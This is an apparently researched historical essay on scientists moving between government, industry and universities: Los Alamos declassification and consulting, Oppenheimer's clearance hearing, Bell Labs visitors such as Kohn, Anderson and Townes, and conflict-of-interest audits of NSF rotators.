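Soon after the surrender, scientists began asking to publish work they did not consider secret. The laboratory had no clear procedure at first, but a committee under Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, drew up a guide to what the government could release and in what order. Oppenheimer and Bacher helped write it, so two professors who had gone to Los Alamos had a say in what their colleagues could take home.

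The guide allowed the release of instruments and techniques, and of basic physics and chemistry for most elements. It excluded information on elements of special importance to the bomb, such as plutonium, and Bradbury expected methods of building a bomb to be among the last things released. In June 1946 Frederic de Hoffmann, on loan from Harvard, began reviewing the laboratory's reports. Each report his group approved went to six more reviewers, including a senior scientist, a patent adviser and an Army security officer, and then to headquarters at Oak Ridge for a decision. Clear cases took about two weeks.

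By the end of 1946 the group had reviewed roughly 1,000 reports. It judged about 700 unsuitable and sent about 320 to Oak Ridge, which approved some 250. About 50 had reached a journal or been approved for one. The laboratory lent declassified reports to former staff, partly to help their research and partly to show them how much they could now discuss.

The wartime scientists were also supposed to write up the laboratory's technical knowledge in 17 volumes. Reviewers considered only two of these, on experimental techniques and numerical methods, fit for complete release. Many authors had left and were reluctant or unable to finish their chapters. By January 1947 the project had issued two volumes and part of a third.

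The public got an official account of the whole bomb project much sooner. Its author was Henry Smyth, the Princeton professor who had complained in 1943 when Los Alamos recruited his colleagues. The government released it on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Smyth Report*. President Truman personally approved the release. *Restricted Data* (2017), a blog on the history of nuclear secrecy, reports no other known case of a secret weapon's makers publishing its history within days of its first use.

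Smyth explained in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that he was writing for scientists and engineers who could help other citizens understand the bomb. Returning professors had official permission to discuss anything in the report, but it warned that anyone who disclosed more without authorization faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Restricted Data's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) finds this combination of permission and warning almost comic. Bradbury called the report "the bible of all security officers".

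Smyth wrote mostly about physics. The Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* argues that this misled readers, because the harder problems were in the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering he largely left out. His focus on physics probably also let physicists say more in public than the chemists and engineers who had worked beside them, and get more of the credit.

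### Professors as consultants

Some senior scientists left determined to have nothing more to do with weapons. According to Truslow and Smith, a larger number thought the work had to continue and were willing to help. The laboratory made them consultants, and they came back from time to time to work on problems that often dated from the war. It paid their travel costs and a daily fee. Fifty-seven outsiders, who were either consultants or staff of other project laboratories, attended a six-day technical conference in August 1946.

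Consulting let the laboratory keep access to people it could no longer employ, and it let the professors go on reading secret reports in their own field. Consultants could also supervise and examine students whose theses were secret. A university that wanted to use the laboratory therefore had a reason to keep cleared professors on its faculty.

But Bradbury told the universities in 1946 that consultants, like students, would need security clearance. He said investigators wanted to know where a student and his parents were born, whom he associated with, whether he drank, and whether he was "a campus radical" or "a soap-box orator". He added that such things did not necessarily count against anyone and that clearance was very rarely refused.

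Clearance also limited what a professor could publish from a university. Bethe returned to Cornell but remained a consultant to Los Alamos. In 1950 he argued against the hydrogen bomb in an article for *Scientific American*. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb project in 1947, demanded cuts and had about 3,000 printed copies burned, although Bethe said he had used only public information. Cornell did not dismiss him, and he published the shortened article.

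### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer had more to lose as an adviser than any other scientist from Los Alamos. He returned to teaching and in 1947 became director of the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research institute in Princeton. He also chaired the commission's main scientific advisory committee, which in 1949 advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman rejected the advice. Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but stayed on as a consultant.

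In December 1953 Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and a supporter of the hydrogen bomb, told Oppenheimer that his clearance was suspended. Oppenheimer could have quietly given up the consultancy, but he chose to contest the charges. The charges included his Communist associations before and during the war, a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach made on behalf of the Soviet Union, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

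A three-member board heard the case in the spring of 1954. The commission's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not allowed to see. Rabi, who had been a consultant to Los Alamos, told the board that the proceeding was unnecessary: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period."

The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On June 29, the day before his contract was due to run out, the commission agreed by four votes to one. Henry Smyth, by then a commissioner, dissented.

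The commission had no power over Oppenheimer's salary, and the institute kept him as director until 1966, even though Strauss was one of its trustees. But he lost access to the secrets he needed to advise the government, along with much of his public standing. A university post could protect a consultant's livelihood but not this kind of influence, which the government could give and take away.

Other consultants could see from Oppenheimer's case that they might lose their clearance for disagreeing with policy. The original charges had treated his advice on the hydrogen bomb as a security matter, and the board had counted his conduct over it against him. The case was arguably exceptional, because Oppenheimer had admitted lying to security officers, he had powerful enemies, and the hearing took place at the height of the hunt for Communists in American government. The commission's majority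 also left the hydrogen bomb out of its reasons. It is impossible to know from the hearing how many consultants kept quiet for fear of losing their clearance, because people who decide not to speak rarely leave a record of it.

In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the commission had violated its own rules and that the process had been biased and unfair. Oppenheimer had died in 1967, so the order corrected the record but could not restore his role as an adviser.

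### The Federation of Atomic Scientists

Other scientists tried to influence policy from outside government. In the autumn of 1945, groups at Los Alamos, Chicago, Oak Ridge and elsewhere formed local associations, which united in November as the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The federation soon widened its membership and became the Federation of American Scientists. William Higinbotham, who had led the electronics group at Los Alamos, ran its campaign in Washington.

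The federation first opposed a bill that would have let military officers run atomic energy and would have imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill, which dismayed many younger scientists, who lobbied members of Congress, gave talks and wrote for newspapers. As scientists returned to their universities, the campuses became natural places for local branches and public lectures. Robert Wilson, who had led the physics research division at Los Alamos, went on to Harvard and then Cornell and served as the federation's chairman. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the Chicago laboratory started in December 1945, gave scientists a place to publish longer arguments.

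Congress dropped the first bill and in August 1946 passed the McMahon Act, which put atomic energy under a civilian commission. The scientists had less success in limiting secrecy. The act treated information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it until the commission released it, and it allowed the death penalty for the most serious offenses. A professor on campus could criticize atomic policy freely but could not always disclose the technical facts behind the criticism.

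It's hard to say how much university posts helped the campaign. Higinbotham did not have one. The scientists' fame certainly helped, since members of Congress wanted to meet the people who had built the bomb. A professorship probably mattered more later, when the novelty had worn off and critics needed a salary that did not come from the government.

### What belonged to the end of a war

Several of these conditions are unlikely to recur in an ordinary leave. Almost everyone at Los Alamos became free to go at the same time because the job was finished, and the laboratory had too little housing to keep them all. Bradbury could therefore help people find work elsewhere, while an employer in the middle of an urgent project would have more reason to keep them.

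The universities were also unusually eager to hire, because they had gone years without many of their physicists and now had crowds of returning students to teach. Scientists who had worked in secret were offered better jobs than the ones they had left, even though few had published much since 1942, a gap that a professor would normally have to explain. By the summer of 1946, the same shortage of teachers was already making it harder to take leave again, as Stewart's complaint about requests for leave shows.

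The government also had its own reasons for openness. It wanted the public to understand a weapon that had just ended the war, and it needed scientists to keep helping with later weapons. No company had a product to protect, though patent advisers checked each report before release.

The divide between technique and design seems to have been more than a temporary arrangement. Scientists brought home instruments and general methods within months, while the details of the bomb were withheld for decades. The original typescript of the sequel, Manhattan District (1947), mentions a new design for a "composite" bomb that used both plutonium and uranium-235. That sentence was missing from the version the laboratory released in 1961.

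## Memoirs and oral histories: academics at Bell Labs

Professors who consulted for Los Alamos after the war needed a security clearance, which the government could withdraw. To spend a summer at Bell Labs in the 1950s, a professor mostly needed a department head who wanted him there.

AT&T, which ran most of America's telephones, and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, each owned half of Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to the Physics History Network's *Bell Telephone Laboratories*, the labs mainly designed and supported equipment such as exchange switches, and only a few of their staff did basic research. Those few made Bell a leading center of solid-state physics, the study of metals, crystals and other solids. They included John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley, who invented the transistor.

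As with most memoirs, the evidence about visitors comes largely from people who did very well. In *Walter Kohn*, an autobiographical essay for his 1998 Nobel Prize, Kohn thanked Bell for "my growing up from amateur to professional". The physicists Philip Anderson, Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow also won Nobel Prizes. The other accounts of Kohn are friendly too. Pierre Hohenberg, who wrote a separate article titled *Walter Kohn* (Hohenberg and Langer, 2017), had coauthored Kohn's most famous paper and worked at Bell for two decades, and Langer had been Kohn's student.

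### How a professor came to visit

Professors who spent a summer at Bell went as consultants and needed no leave of absence, because the summer fell outside the teaching year. Some visited more often. Anderson recalled that Joaquin Luttinger, a theorist then teaching at the University of Pennsylvania, also lectured at Bell about every two weeks.

At first there was no formal visitor program. In *Interview of Philip W. Anderson* (Hoddeson, 1988), Anderson said that department heads chose visitors on the advice of colleagues. He guessed that the theorist Conyers Herring had recommended Walter Kohn, but Kohn credited John Van Vleck of Harvard, who had also fought to get Anderson hired.

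The visitors then changed how Bell treated its own theorists. Each Bell theorist served a particular group of experimenters, and managers judged him largely on how useful he was to that group. The visitors could travel, hire junior researchers and hold their own research contracts. Anderson remembered that they also got about $50 a day when he was getting something like $15. In the mid-1950s Bell's theorists asked for their own department, with a rotating head, postdoctoral researchers and a large budget for visitors, and management agreed to all of it.

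From then on Bell had something like a program, with a budget and a habit of inviting people but no standard term or duties. The visits were partly a way to recruit. Zangwill (2014), in *The education of Walter Kohn and the creation of density functional theory*, quotes Anderson's later recollection that Kohn and Luttinger had become so useful that the managers "desperately wanted to attract them permanently".

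### Walter Kohn, consultant from 1953 to 1966

Kohn had trained in nuclear theory and came to solids almost by accident. In the summer of 1949 he worked at Polaroid, the camera company, on how charged particles leave an image on a photographic plate. He asked Van Vleck about things he didn't understand, and Van Vleck, who was about to go on leave, concluded that Kohn knew the subject and asked him to teach his Harvard course on solid-state physics. The next year the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, which had just lost its solid-state group, hired Kohn to teach the same subject. He was already a solid-state physicist when he reached Bell, but he had not yet worked on semiconductors, the materials used in transistors.

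In the spring of 1953, Bell and McGill University each offered Kohn a permanent job. Carnegie kept him by promoting him to associate professor after only three semesters. According to Zangwill, the talks with Bell then turned into a summer consulting arrangement. Kohn's essay mentions only a summer job as Shockley's assistant and leaves out Bell's offer of a permanent one.

Bell chose Kohn's first problem. Walter Brown and Robert Fletcher had been bombarding germanium crystals with fast electrons, and Kohn worked out how much energy an electron needs to knock an atom permanently out of place. It was substantially less than physicists had assumed. Kohn recalled that the work mattered for using transistors in outer space, though this may be partly hindsight, since nobody launched a satellite until 1957.

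At Bell he met the theorists Herring, Gregory Wannier and Peter Wolff, and again saw Anderson, whom he knew from Harvard. In 1954 he began working with Luttinger, who was also there for the summer, on a problem central to the transistor. Pure silicon conducts poorly, but a trace of phosphorus makes it conduct much better, because each phosphorus atom has one more electron than it uses to bond with its neighbors and holds that electron only weakly. Engineers needed to know how strongly the atom held it.

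A full calculation would have had to follow every electron in the crystal. Kohn and Luttinger replaced the crystal with two numbers. One was an effective mass, *m\**, which describes how easily the electron moves among the silicon atoms. The other was a dielectric constant, *κ*, which describes how far the silicon weakens the pull of the phosphorus atom. The spare electron then behaves like the electron in a hydrogen atom, which takes 13.6 electronvolts to remove. In the simplest version the energy needed is

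13.6 × (*m\**/*m*) / *κ*² electronvolts,

where *m* is the ordinary electron mass. With an effective mass of about 0.3*m* and a dielectric constant of about 12, this gives roughly 0.03 electronvolts, so the heat of an ordinary room is enough to free most of the electrons. In real silicon the effective mass depends on the direction in which the electron moves. Kohn and Luttinger handled this with trial solutions, adjusting them to find the lowest energy.

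They finished three substantial papers that autumn, at almost the same time as their competitor Charles Kittel, a former Bell physicist who had moved to Berkeley. In 1957 Kohn published a long review of the theory. He and Luttinger went on to write about how impurities cause electrical resistance. Their last joint work, in the mid-1960s, was on superconductivity. Anderson recalled that every paper by Bell staff needed formal release before publication, and Kohn's Bell work probably went through the same process. His essay doesn't mention it, which suggests it didn't bother him much.

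Kohn had little reason to fear Bell, because Carnegie paid his salary. But Carnegie did not give him tenure until 1958, five years after his first summer at Bell, and did so because the universities of Pennsylvania and Chicago were trying to hire him. His independence in those years seems to have come more from outside job offers than from job security. The Physics History Network's *Walter Kohn* shows that he also consulted for Westinghouse, the electrical company, from 1953 to 1957 and for General Atomics, a nuclear firm, from 1960 to 1972, so for much of his time at Bell he was advising two companies at once. None of the accounts describes a rule about this or an objection to it.

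Some of what Kohn brought back to Carnegie is easy to trace. His first doctoral student there, Daniel Schechter, worked with him on impurities in germanium, and a later student, Vinay Ambegaokar, got a summer job at Bell through him. In the academic year after the summer of 1954, Kohn privately taught quantum mechanics to James Langer, then an undergraduate. Langer remembered him arriving one day and announcing that he had done something "fiendishly clever", possibly the impurity calculation.

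Kohn's most famous work, density functional theory, is harder to credit to Bell. It allows physicists and chemists to calculate a material's properties from the density of its electrons, without tracking each electron. He had the idea in the autumn of 1963, on sabbatical in Paris, while reading about metal alloys, an interest he dated to his Carnegie years. At Bell he had learned how far a simple description of many electrons could go. He had also been left puzzled about why the impurity theory worked so well, and he spent some years on that question. This experience probably helped, but so did his training in Toronto and at Harvard in the mathematics he used for the proof.

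The clearest conflict of loyalty came in 1959, when Kohn agreed to help build a physics department at the new University of California campus in San Diego. While still a Bell consultant, he recruited three Bell scientists to it: Harry Suhl, George Feher and Bernd Matthias. There is no account of Bell objecting, and Bell had itself been trying to hire Kohn. Matthias seems to have kept a position there, since the Physics History Network lists him on Bell's staff until 1980.

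The accounts differ on how the connection ended. Kohn wrote that his contact with Bell gradually diminished after he moved west in 1960, while Hohenberg and Langer describe him traveling there regularly through the 1960s and 1970s. The Physics History Network dates the end of the consultancy to 1966. He may have kept making friendly visits after the paid ones ended.

### Philip Anderson, an employee with professorships

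Anderson joined Bell's staff in 1949, straight from his doctorate, and in his first years he faced pressures that the visitors did not. To stay within his budget, Shockley had to let another physicist, John Richardson, go to make room for him. He assigned Anderson to work on ferroelectrics, crystals with a built-in electric polarization that a voltage can reverse, which Bell hoped to use in memory devices. Anderson came to doubt Shockley's approach, and within about a year Shockley wanted to dismiss him. Kittel and another manager, Stanley Morgan, saved his job because they valued his work on magnetism, though Anderson learned only later how close he had come to losing it. An invited talk to the American Physical Society in 1951 made his position secure.

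Two years after that talk Kohn also worked under Shockley, but he had a job in Pittsburgh to go back to in September.

Once he was safe, hardly anyone told Anderson what to work on, though he thought that Bell's chemists mostly did as they were told. He refused to fill in a company loyalty questionnaire, and nothing happened to him. Bell also hired Harold Lewis, a physicist who had lost his job at the University of California for refusing to sign its loyalty oath, and so gave him more independence than his university had. Anderson put this down to practicality, not liberal principle.

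He did not think that Bell's release procedure existed mainly to protect patents. Bell's physicists felt little need to publish, which may have limited openness more than the release procedure did. They thought that about half of solid-state physics was happening in their own building, so Anderson left many of his ideas in internal memoranda. An outsider would have missed these, whether or not anyone meant to keep them secret.

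Visitors also raised questions of credit. Around 1959 Anderson told Keith Brueckner, a professor visiting for a few weeks, about an unpublished idea for a new kind of superconducting state. Brueckner suggested that it might apply to helium-3, a rare form of helium, and some time later sent Anderson a draft paper on the subject, written with another colleague. Anderson had already given the problem to a student, Pierre Morel, so he marked up the draft and turned it into a paper by all four. He said he would have objected less if only his own credit had been at stake. Nobody could patent the idea, so Bell's lawyers were not involved and the two men had to settle the matter themselves.

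This is Anderson's account, given almost thirty years afterward, and Richardson's version would be worth having. Part of the tape was inaudible, and Anderson reconstructed some of his answers later. But he also described dismissals, poor pay and quarrels, which makes his praise of Bell easier to believe.

Later he split his time between Bell and a visiting professorship at Cambridge, from 1967 to 1975, and then between Bell and Princeton until he retired from Bell in 1984. Because both employers paid him, he could have left either one and still had an income. He was already eminent when he got these terms, however, and a younger scientist could not have counted on them.

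Knowledge moved in both directions between Bell Labs and Cambridge. On an earlier visit to Cambridge, in 1961–62, Anderson lectured to a class that included Brian Josephson, a research student who predicted that a current could flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating barrier. Back at Bell, Anderson and the experimenter John Rowell produced some of the first convincing evidence of the effect. Anderson later recalled that a Bell patent lawyer thought Josephson's paper had left little to patent. At Cambridge in 1975, he and the physicist Sam Edwards published an influential theory of spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms' magnetic moments point in disordered directions. He did much the same kind of physics in both places, so his main conflict was over time, and dividing the appointment resolved most of it. Some professors now divide their time between a university and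 an AI company, and their work in both places may draw on the same confidential work.

### Charles Townes and the laser patent

Townes worked at Bell from 1939 to 1947 and then moved to Columbia University, where he and his students built the maser, a device that amplifies microwaves. It puts molecules into a high-energy state, so that a passing wave makes them release their energy as more of the same wave. Under Columbia's arrangements, the patent went to the Research Corporation, a nonprofit that managed inventions for universities.

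By 1957 Townes was also a consultant to Bell, and he wanted to make a maser for light, which became the laser. He sketched a design in September and discussed it that autumn at Bell with Schawlow, a staff member and his brother-in-law. Schawlow suggested placing the material between two small facing mirrors. Light traveling straight between them would pass through the material repeatedly and grow stronger, while light going in other directions would escape.

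Townes made his first sketch as a professor at Columbia, but Bell paid him to consult, employed Schawlow and had provided the occasion for their conversation. The patent went to Bell, and Townes accepted that. He later said that Bell's lawyers had at first declined to file an application, because light had never mattered to telephone communication, and that he had to press them.

Bell applied for the patent at the end of July 1958, and the two men sent their paper to the *Physical Review* in August. The journal published it in December, more than a year before the patent came through. Filing first did little harm to other scientists, who soon had the whole design.

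Gordon Gould, a Columbia graduate student working under another professor, fared worse. He had talked with Townes in October 1957, and in November he had a notary stamp a notebook containing his own laser design. He did not apply for a patent until 1959 and lost the priority contest to Schawlow and Townes, though he won other laser patents from 1977 onward. Townes was a professor in Gould's department and a named inventor on a company's competing patent, which was a conflict of interest even if nobody behaved badly. A student may reasonably wonder whether a professor is listening as a teacher or as a consultant, and in 1957 no one seems to have thought to tell students which companies their professors advised.

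Townes kept his Columbia salary throughout and could publish what he liked after a short delay for legal review. Columbia gained prestige and physics research from the arrangement, but it did not get the patent.

### Why Bell could be so open

In most of the country AT&T had no competitor for telephone service. Regulators set its prices to cover its costs, including much of the work at Bell Labs, plus a fair profit. A rival could not use Kohn and Luttinger's published work on silicon to take away AT&T's customers. Better transistors, whoever made them, would eventually make the telephone network cheaper to run.

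AT&T also had to keep the government satisfied. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate it from Western Electric. Under the settlement of January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents to almost anyone who asked, usually for free, and its future patents at reasonable royalties. It also had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications. After that, Bell could earn royalties from the laser patent but could not use it to keep other companies out of the field.

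The settlement cannot explain all of Bell's openness, because some of it came earlier. In 1952 Bell taught transistor manufacture to companies that had paid $25,000 in advance for a license, and Kohn started in 1953. The lawsuit was already pending, so the managers may have been trying to look generous. But Bell had kept the transistor secret from December 1947 to June 1948, while its lawyers prepared the patent applications.

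Companies that sold to competitive markets had less room for any of this. Anderson recalled that fundamental research was beginning to collapse at Westinghouse, and then at General Electric, by the late 1950s, and that Bell hired three of their theorists. This is evidence from only two companies, and he was describing rivals. But frontier labs are more like those companies than like Bell, since a competitor can build a published training method into its next model. Consultants to these labs should expect the lawyers to spend longer on a paper than Bell's spent on the laser.

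## Audits: professors on loan to the National Science Foundation

Professors on loan to NSF have a say over other researchers' grants, unlike those who visited Bell Labs. They choose outside reviewers for grant proposals, weigh the reviews and recommend which projects to fund. NSF pays for about a quarter of the federally supported basic research at American universities, and the professors later return to a university that competes for that money. Government auditors have examined this arrangement repeatedly since 1981, so the evidence on divided loyalty is much more detailed than the few memoirs from Bell.

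### The terms of the loan

Most rotators come to NSF under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 and can stay for at most four years. NSF and the university sign an agreement that lists the professor's salary and benefits, and NSF reimburses the university for most of the cost.

GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) also describes a smaller group of visiting scientists, who take unpaid leave from their universities and become temporary federal employees, usually for a year. They can do the same job as professors on loan, but they cannot earn more than the federal maximum for the post, a cap that does not apply to professors on loan. In fiscal year 2017, 63 of the 162 rotators on loan earned more than $187,000, the top rate for senior federal executives. Those 63 earned about $224,000 on average, and the highest salary was about $311,000. More than half of the 63 worked in the computer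 science and engineering directorates, fields in which NSF said federal pay was not necessarily competitive.

Like the "no loss no gain" rule at Los Alamos, these terms keep a professor's pay roughly the same, even if the professor quarrels with NSF and leaves early.

From 2008 to 2017, rotators on loan made up about 12 percent of NSF's workforce and 17 percent of its staff costs, an average of $42.7 million a year. The visiting scientists made up another 3 percent of the workforce. Both groups were more prominent among the staff who choose what NSF funds. In 2016 they filled 178 of the 506 posts for program officers, who manage the review of proposals. In November 2017 rotators on loan headed six of NSF's seven scientific directorates.

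Universities also pay a share of rotators' salaries and benefits. NSF used to ask them for 15 percent and usually got less, so it required 10 percent for agreements negotiated from fiscal year 2017 on. Of the first 55 rotators under this rule, 54 came from institutions that paid, and 16 of those institutions paid more than they had to. This is weak evidence that universities think the loans are worthwhile, because a university that found 10 percent too expensive may never have reached an agreement. One rotator warned GAO that small or publicly funded universities might not have the money.

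Borrowing a professor usually costs NSF more than hiring someone. In her 2015 testimony to Congress, *Statement of Allison C. Lerner*, NSF's inspector general put the extra cost at about $6.7 million a year for 184 rotators (staff on loan), or more than $36,000 each. The extra money went mainly to salaries above the federal average and living expenses near Washington.

Lerner testified that her auditors had found no one at NSF responsible for measuring the rotators' impact. Three years later, GAO found that NSF still had no agency-wide strategy for balancing rotators against permanent staff. NSF officials said the agency had not done a full evaluation partly because rotators work so closely with permanent staff that it is difficult to evaluate them separately.

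NSF finally produced an evaluation of the loan program in June 2022, and GAO closed its recommendation. NSF concluded that the program appears to help it meet its goals at a lower cost than it otherwise could. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Lerner's figures, although NSF and Lerner may have counted different things, and NSF was judging its own program. GAO had asked only what rotators did for NSF. These audits did not examine whether a university department was better off when its professor returned.

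### Time for their own research

NSF gives rotators time to keep up their research, which is the most likely way for a loan to benefit the university. Under its Independent Research/Development program, staff could spend up to 50 of the 250 working days in a year on their own research, and NSF counted this as official duty. It also paid for travel, including trips back to the rotator's own laboratory. The limit was 20 percent of working time, the same share as Harvard's cap on outside work, though for rotators the outside work is their university research.

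Travel for the program's 314 participants cost $1.8 million in 2010, and rotators and visiting scientists took 90 percent of the trips. The inspector general's auditors reported in 2012 that NSF had not set goals for the program or worked out how the absences affected its workload. Since fiscal year 2017 NSF has limited rotators on new agreements to 12 paid trips home a year. The limit changed little for most of them, because more than 80 percent of participants had been going home less than once a month.

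The time rotators spend at their home universities costs money and also divides their loyalties. A rotator who flies home every month to meet doctoral students stays a working scientist, but also spends time with colleagues who may be writing proposals to NSF. A professor who gave up research for four years would have fewer such ties, but would bring less back and would probably judge proposals less well.

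Another change may have weakened NSF's protection against conflicts of interest. NSF used to pay rotators up to $10,000 a year to replace consulting income if they stopped consulting during the loan. It ended these payments for new agreements in fiscal year 2017 because other science agencies typically did not make them. Rotators may still consult in their own time if NSF's lawyers approve, but they now lose money by giving up a client.

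### Conflicts of interest, 1981 to 2015

The early scandals mostly involved grants that NSF gave to its own temporary staff. GAO's *National Science Foundation Conflict of Interest Problems* (1981) reported "a significant number of problem cases" among scientists who came for a year or two. NSF officials awarded grants to temporary colleagues in their own unit, or to researchers who were about to join it, and sometimes overrode negative reviews. In other cases they reviewed a proposal under one researcher's name and gave the grant to another. Some scientists negotiated for a job at NSF while it was considering their grant.

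NSF also barred former staff from discussing a possible grant with its officials for at least a year. Mervis's *New Inspector General Finds NSF Resistant to Oversight* describes how NSF broke this rule for a former program director who had become a sociologist at the University of Maryland. When the agency's first inspector general objected, officials showed little concern and promised to do better.

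The best-documented case involves a rotator who joined NSF in March 2012. Lerner (2015), in *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest*, did not name her, her university or her field. Her university supervisor worried that her move might stop the university from getting NSF grants. NSF's ethics officer explained in a conference call that the university could still apply and that only the rotator would have to recuse herself. Everyone involved therefore knew about the conflict before she started, but nobody wrote a plan for handling it.

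The uncertainty was over letters of support, in which a scientist backs someone else's proposal. The rotator had often signed such letters at her university. The division's adviser on conflicts of interest asked her for a list of the proposals that included her letters, which he said she never sent. She said he never gave her a written answer, so she and her NSF supervisor agreed to take "the very safe route" and pass such proposals to other program officers. She still handled several of them. She had written the letter for one of them herself and had recently worked with both scientists leading the project.

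She also missed the in-person ethics course and took a less detailed online version on the last day of the year. She filed a blank financial disclosure form about a year late. She said she had inherited a backlog of proposals and had put off everything that was not crucial. The excuse is quite believable, which is part of the problem, since most rotators arrive busy and have never worked for the government.

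In March 2013 the ethics officer recommended ending the rotator's assignment and having another division re-examine the grants. The directorate's deputy head put the rotator's NSF supervisor in charge of the first re-examination, although he had been defending her, and the two agreed not to tell the reviewer where she worked. The reviewer noticed the connection himself and wrote that he was worried about bias. By then the supervisor had already told his managers that the reviewer had found no bias. The supervisor later lied to the inspector general's investigators.

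For the second attempt, NSF chose a reviewer from outside the directorate and again withheld the rotator's connections to avoid influencing her, although reviewers needed that information to judge the grants. She reported that the grants seemed to comply with NSF's procedures, but doubted that her own division would have approved the disputed one. When investigators told her about the letter and the collaboration, she withdrew her finding on procedure and said she would not have made the award.

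It is unclear whether the conflict of interest changed the decision. The rotator told investigators that she had not read the proposal before approving it. Her predecessor, also a rotator, had already promised the money and negotiated the budget, and he expected her to honor his commitment. A third program officer had written the justification and signed her name to it, as he had done for other rotators for years. If their accounts are right, her predecessor's promise explains the grant better than her friendship with the applicants. But two of the three outside reviews were negative, and a program officer without ties to the applicants might have asked why NSF was funding the proposal.

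An investigation like this can establish who broke which rule. Showing bias would require comparing the success of rotators' former collaborators with that of similar applicants, using some independent measure of the proposals' quality. Lerner's office does not attempt that, and she told Congress that it does not assess the scientific merit of the research NSF funds.

NSF moved to dismiss the supervisor and a program officer who had leaked the ethics officer's recommendations to an online science magazine, and both retired. The rotator, however, returned to her university when her agreement ran out. A guaranteed job to return to lets a professor on loan dissent without fear, but it also limits how far the host can punish carelessness.

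### Who must stand aside, from what

Congress responded with a law in January 2017. Its clause on *Personnel oversight* (2017), in the U.S. Code, requires NSF to improve how it documents and manages "any known conflict of interest" of people on temporary assignment, and to justify to Congress each year every rotator salary above the top federal executive rate. The NSF Office of Inspector General was already auditing NSF's controls, and it published *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017) that June. An invented case shows how the rules described in that report should work and where the auditors found them failing.

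Suppose a chemist agrees to manage one of NSF's grant programs for two years. In her first spring, the program receives a proposal from a colleague at her own university whom she barely knows, and another from a former co-author who works elsewhere.

The first proposal is simple in principle. She must recuse herself completely because she belongs to an organization with a financial interest in the grant. She cannot pick the reviewers, read their reviews or make a recommendation, and another program officer takes over. If her division director is on loan from the same university, the director must also step aside and someone else must approve the decision.

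NSF's main technical safeguard is a warning banner in the computer system that holds its grant records. The auditors found that all but one of the rotators then serving had a flag to trigger it. When the auditors asked three rotators to open records on which they had a conflict, all three could click past the banner, though they were visibly uncomfortable doing so. One of them, a division director, could open the confidential reviews of a proposal she had once submitted. An official also confirmed that the system would let a program officer with a conflict recommend a grant. NSF decided that the risk of rotators opening their own proposals was too low to justify changing the system. The auditors replied that NSF could at least make sure, without expensive software, that it never assigned such proposals to the wrong person.

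The co-author's proposal is harder because the chemist has to raise the problem herself. NSF requires her to get the conflicts official's permission before taking part in anything where a reasonable person would question her impartiality. She should report the joint work, hand over the proposal and wait for a written decision. If the collaboration is recent, she should stand aside, as she does for her university. If it ended decades ago, the official might let her continue. NSF's lawyers admitted that the banner system could not hold all the information about conflicts, and said each person was responsible for remembering their own. The rotator of 2012 failed at this step, and a law about "known" conflicts might not have caught the failure.

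Even if the chemist recuses herself completely from both proposals, they still compete with the rest of the program for a limited budget, so each rival proposal she turns down leaves more money for her university and her co-author. The rules that the auditors describe apply to individual proposals. A stricter rule would move the whole competition to another program officer, but in a small program that might leave the chemist with little to do.

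Professors on loan to NSF, known as rotators, may also want grants of their own. NSF removes them as principal investigators from their active grants before they arrive. While they serve, they cannot submit new proposals, though they can ask to continue earlier work. The auditors found that in 2014 three rotators had submitted full proposals that NSF's system listed as new projects. NSF funded two of them, one for $329,667 after the rotator had left and the other for $783,506 on the rotator's last day. NSF's lawyers considered two of the three proposals to be continuations, although none of the three referred to earlier work.

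When her two years at NSF end, the chemist can hold an NSF grant immediately, but for one year she cannot deal with NSF officials about it, so a colleague has to act as her substitute negotiator. She also cannot represent anyone before any federal official on specific matters that were pending under her responsibility in her last year at NSF. This ban lasts two years, but it is permanent for the matters she handled personally.

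The 2012 rotator got around the first of these rules. Soon after she went home, her university applied for $14 million for a project she would lead. The university named a substitute negotiator, but she discussed the proposal with NSF staff anyway. NSF's grants office did not know it should refuse to talk to her, because her application carried a new identification number without the warning attached to her old one. Someone had created the new number about a month after she left, apparently from inside NSF. More than 1,600 people there could have done so, and the system kept no record of who created it.

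By 2017 NSF had cut the number of people who could create or edit these numbers to 119, but the auditors still found 93 pairs of records with identical names and email addresses. They also found that two of the 11 grants they checked, all made to former rotators within a year of their leaving, had no substitute negotiator. Of 25 rotators who had left, 19 had a form on file recording an exit interview about these restrictions.

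The auditors chose these 25 rotators and 11 grants by judgment, not at random, and did not extrapolate from them, so their findings do not show that a quarter of all rotators left without an interview. They searched NSF's entire award databases for some problems, however, including program officers who had recommended grants to their own institutions. They found cases of noncompliance but did "not identify any instances of fraud, illegal acts, violations, or abuse".

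This is only partly reassuring, because such a search depends on the database listing the person who made the decision. In the 2012 case, it listed someone who had not read the proposal. The search would also miss a co-author at another university.

### Rotators as supervisors, and the program in 2026

The next dispute was about authority over staff. In July 2022 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets employment rules for the federal government, said that people on loan from outside the government could lead projects but could not rate, reward or discipline federal employees. It had told GAO that letting them do so would break the law and create a serious conflict of interest for everyone involved.

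NSF used rotators, who are staff on loan, as supervisors even though this was not allowed. In October 2024, 27 of the agency's 279 supervisors were rotators, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). They directly supervised 197 of its 2,002 employees and indirectly supervised another 827. Half of the division directors were rotators. The personnel office had confirmed the prohibition in September 2024, yet over the next three months NSF advertised two more supervisory jobs as open to rotators.

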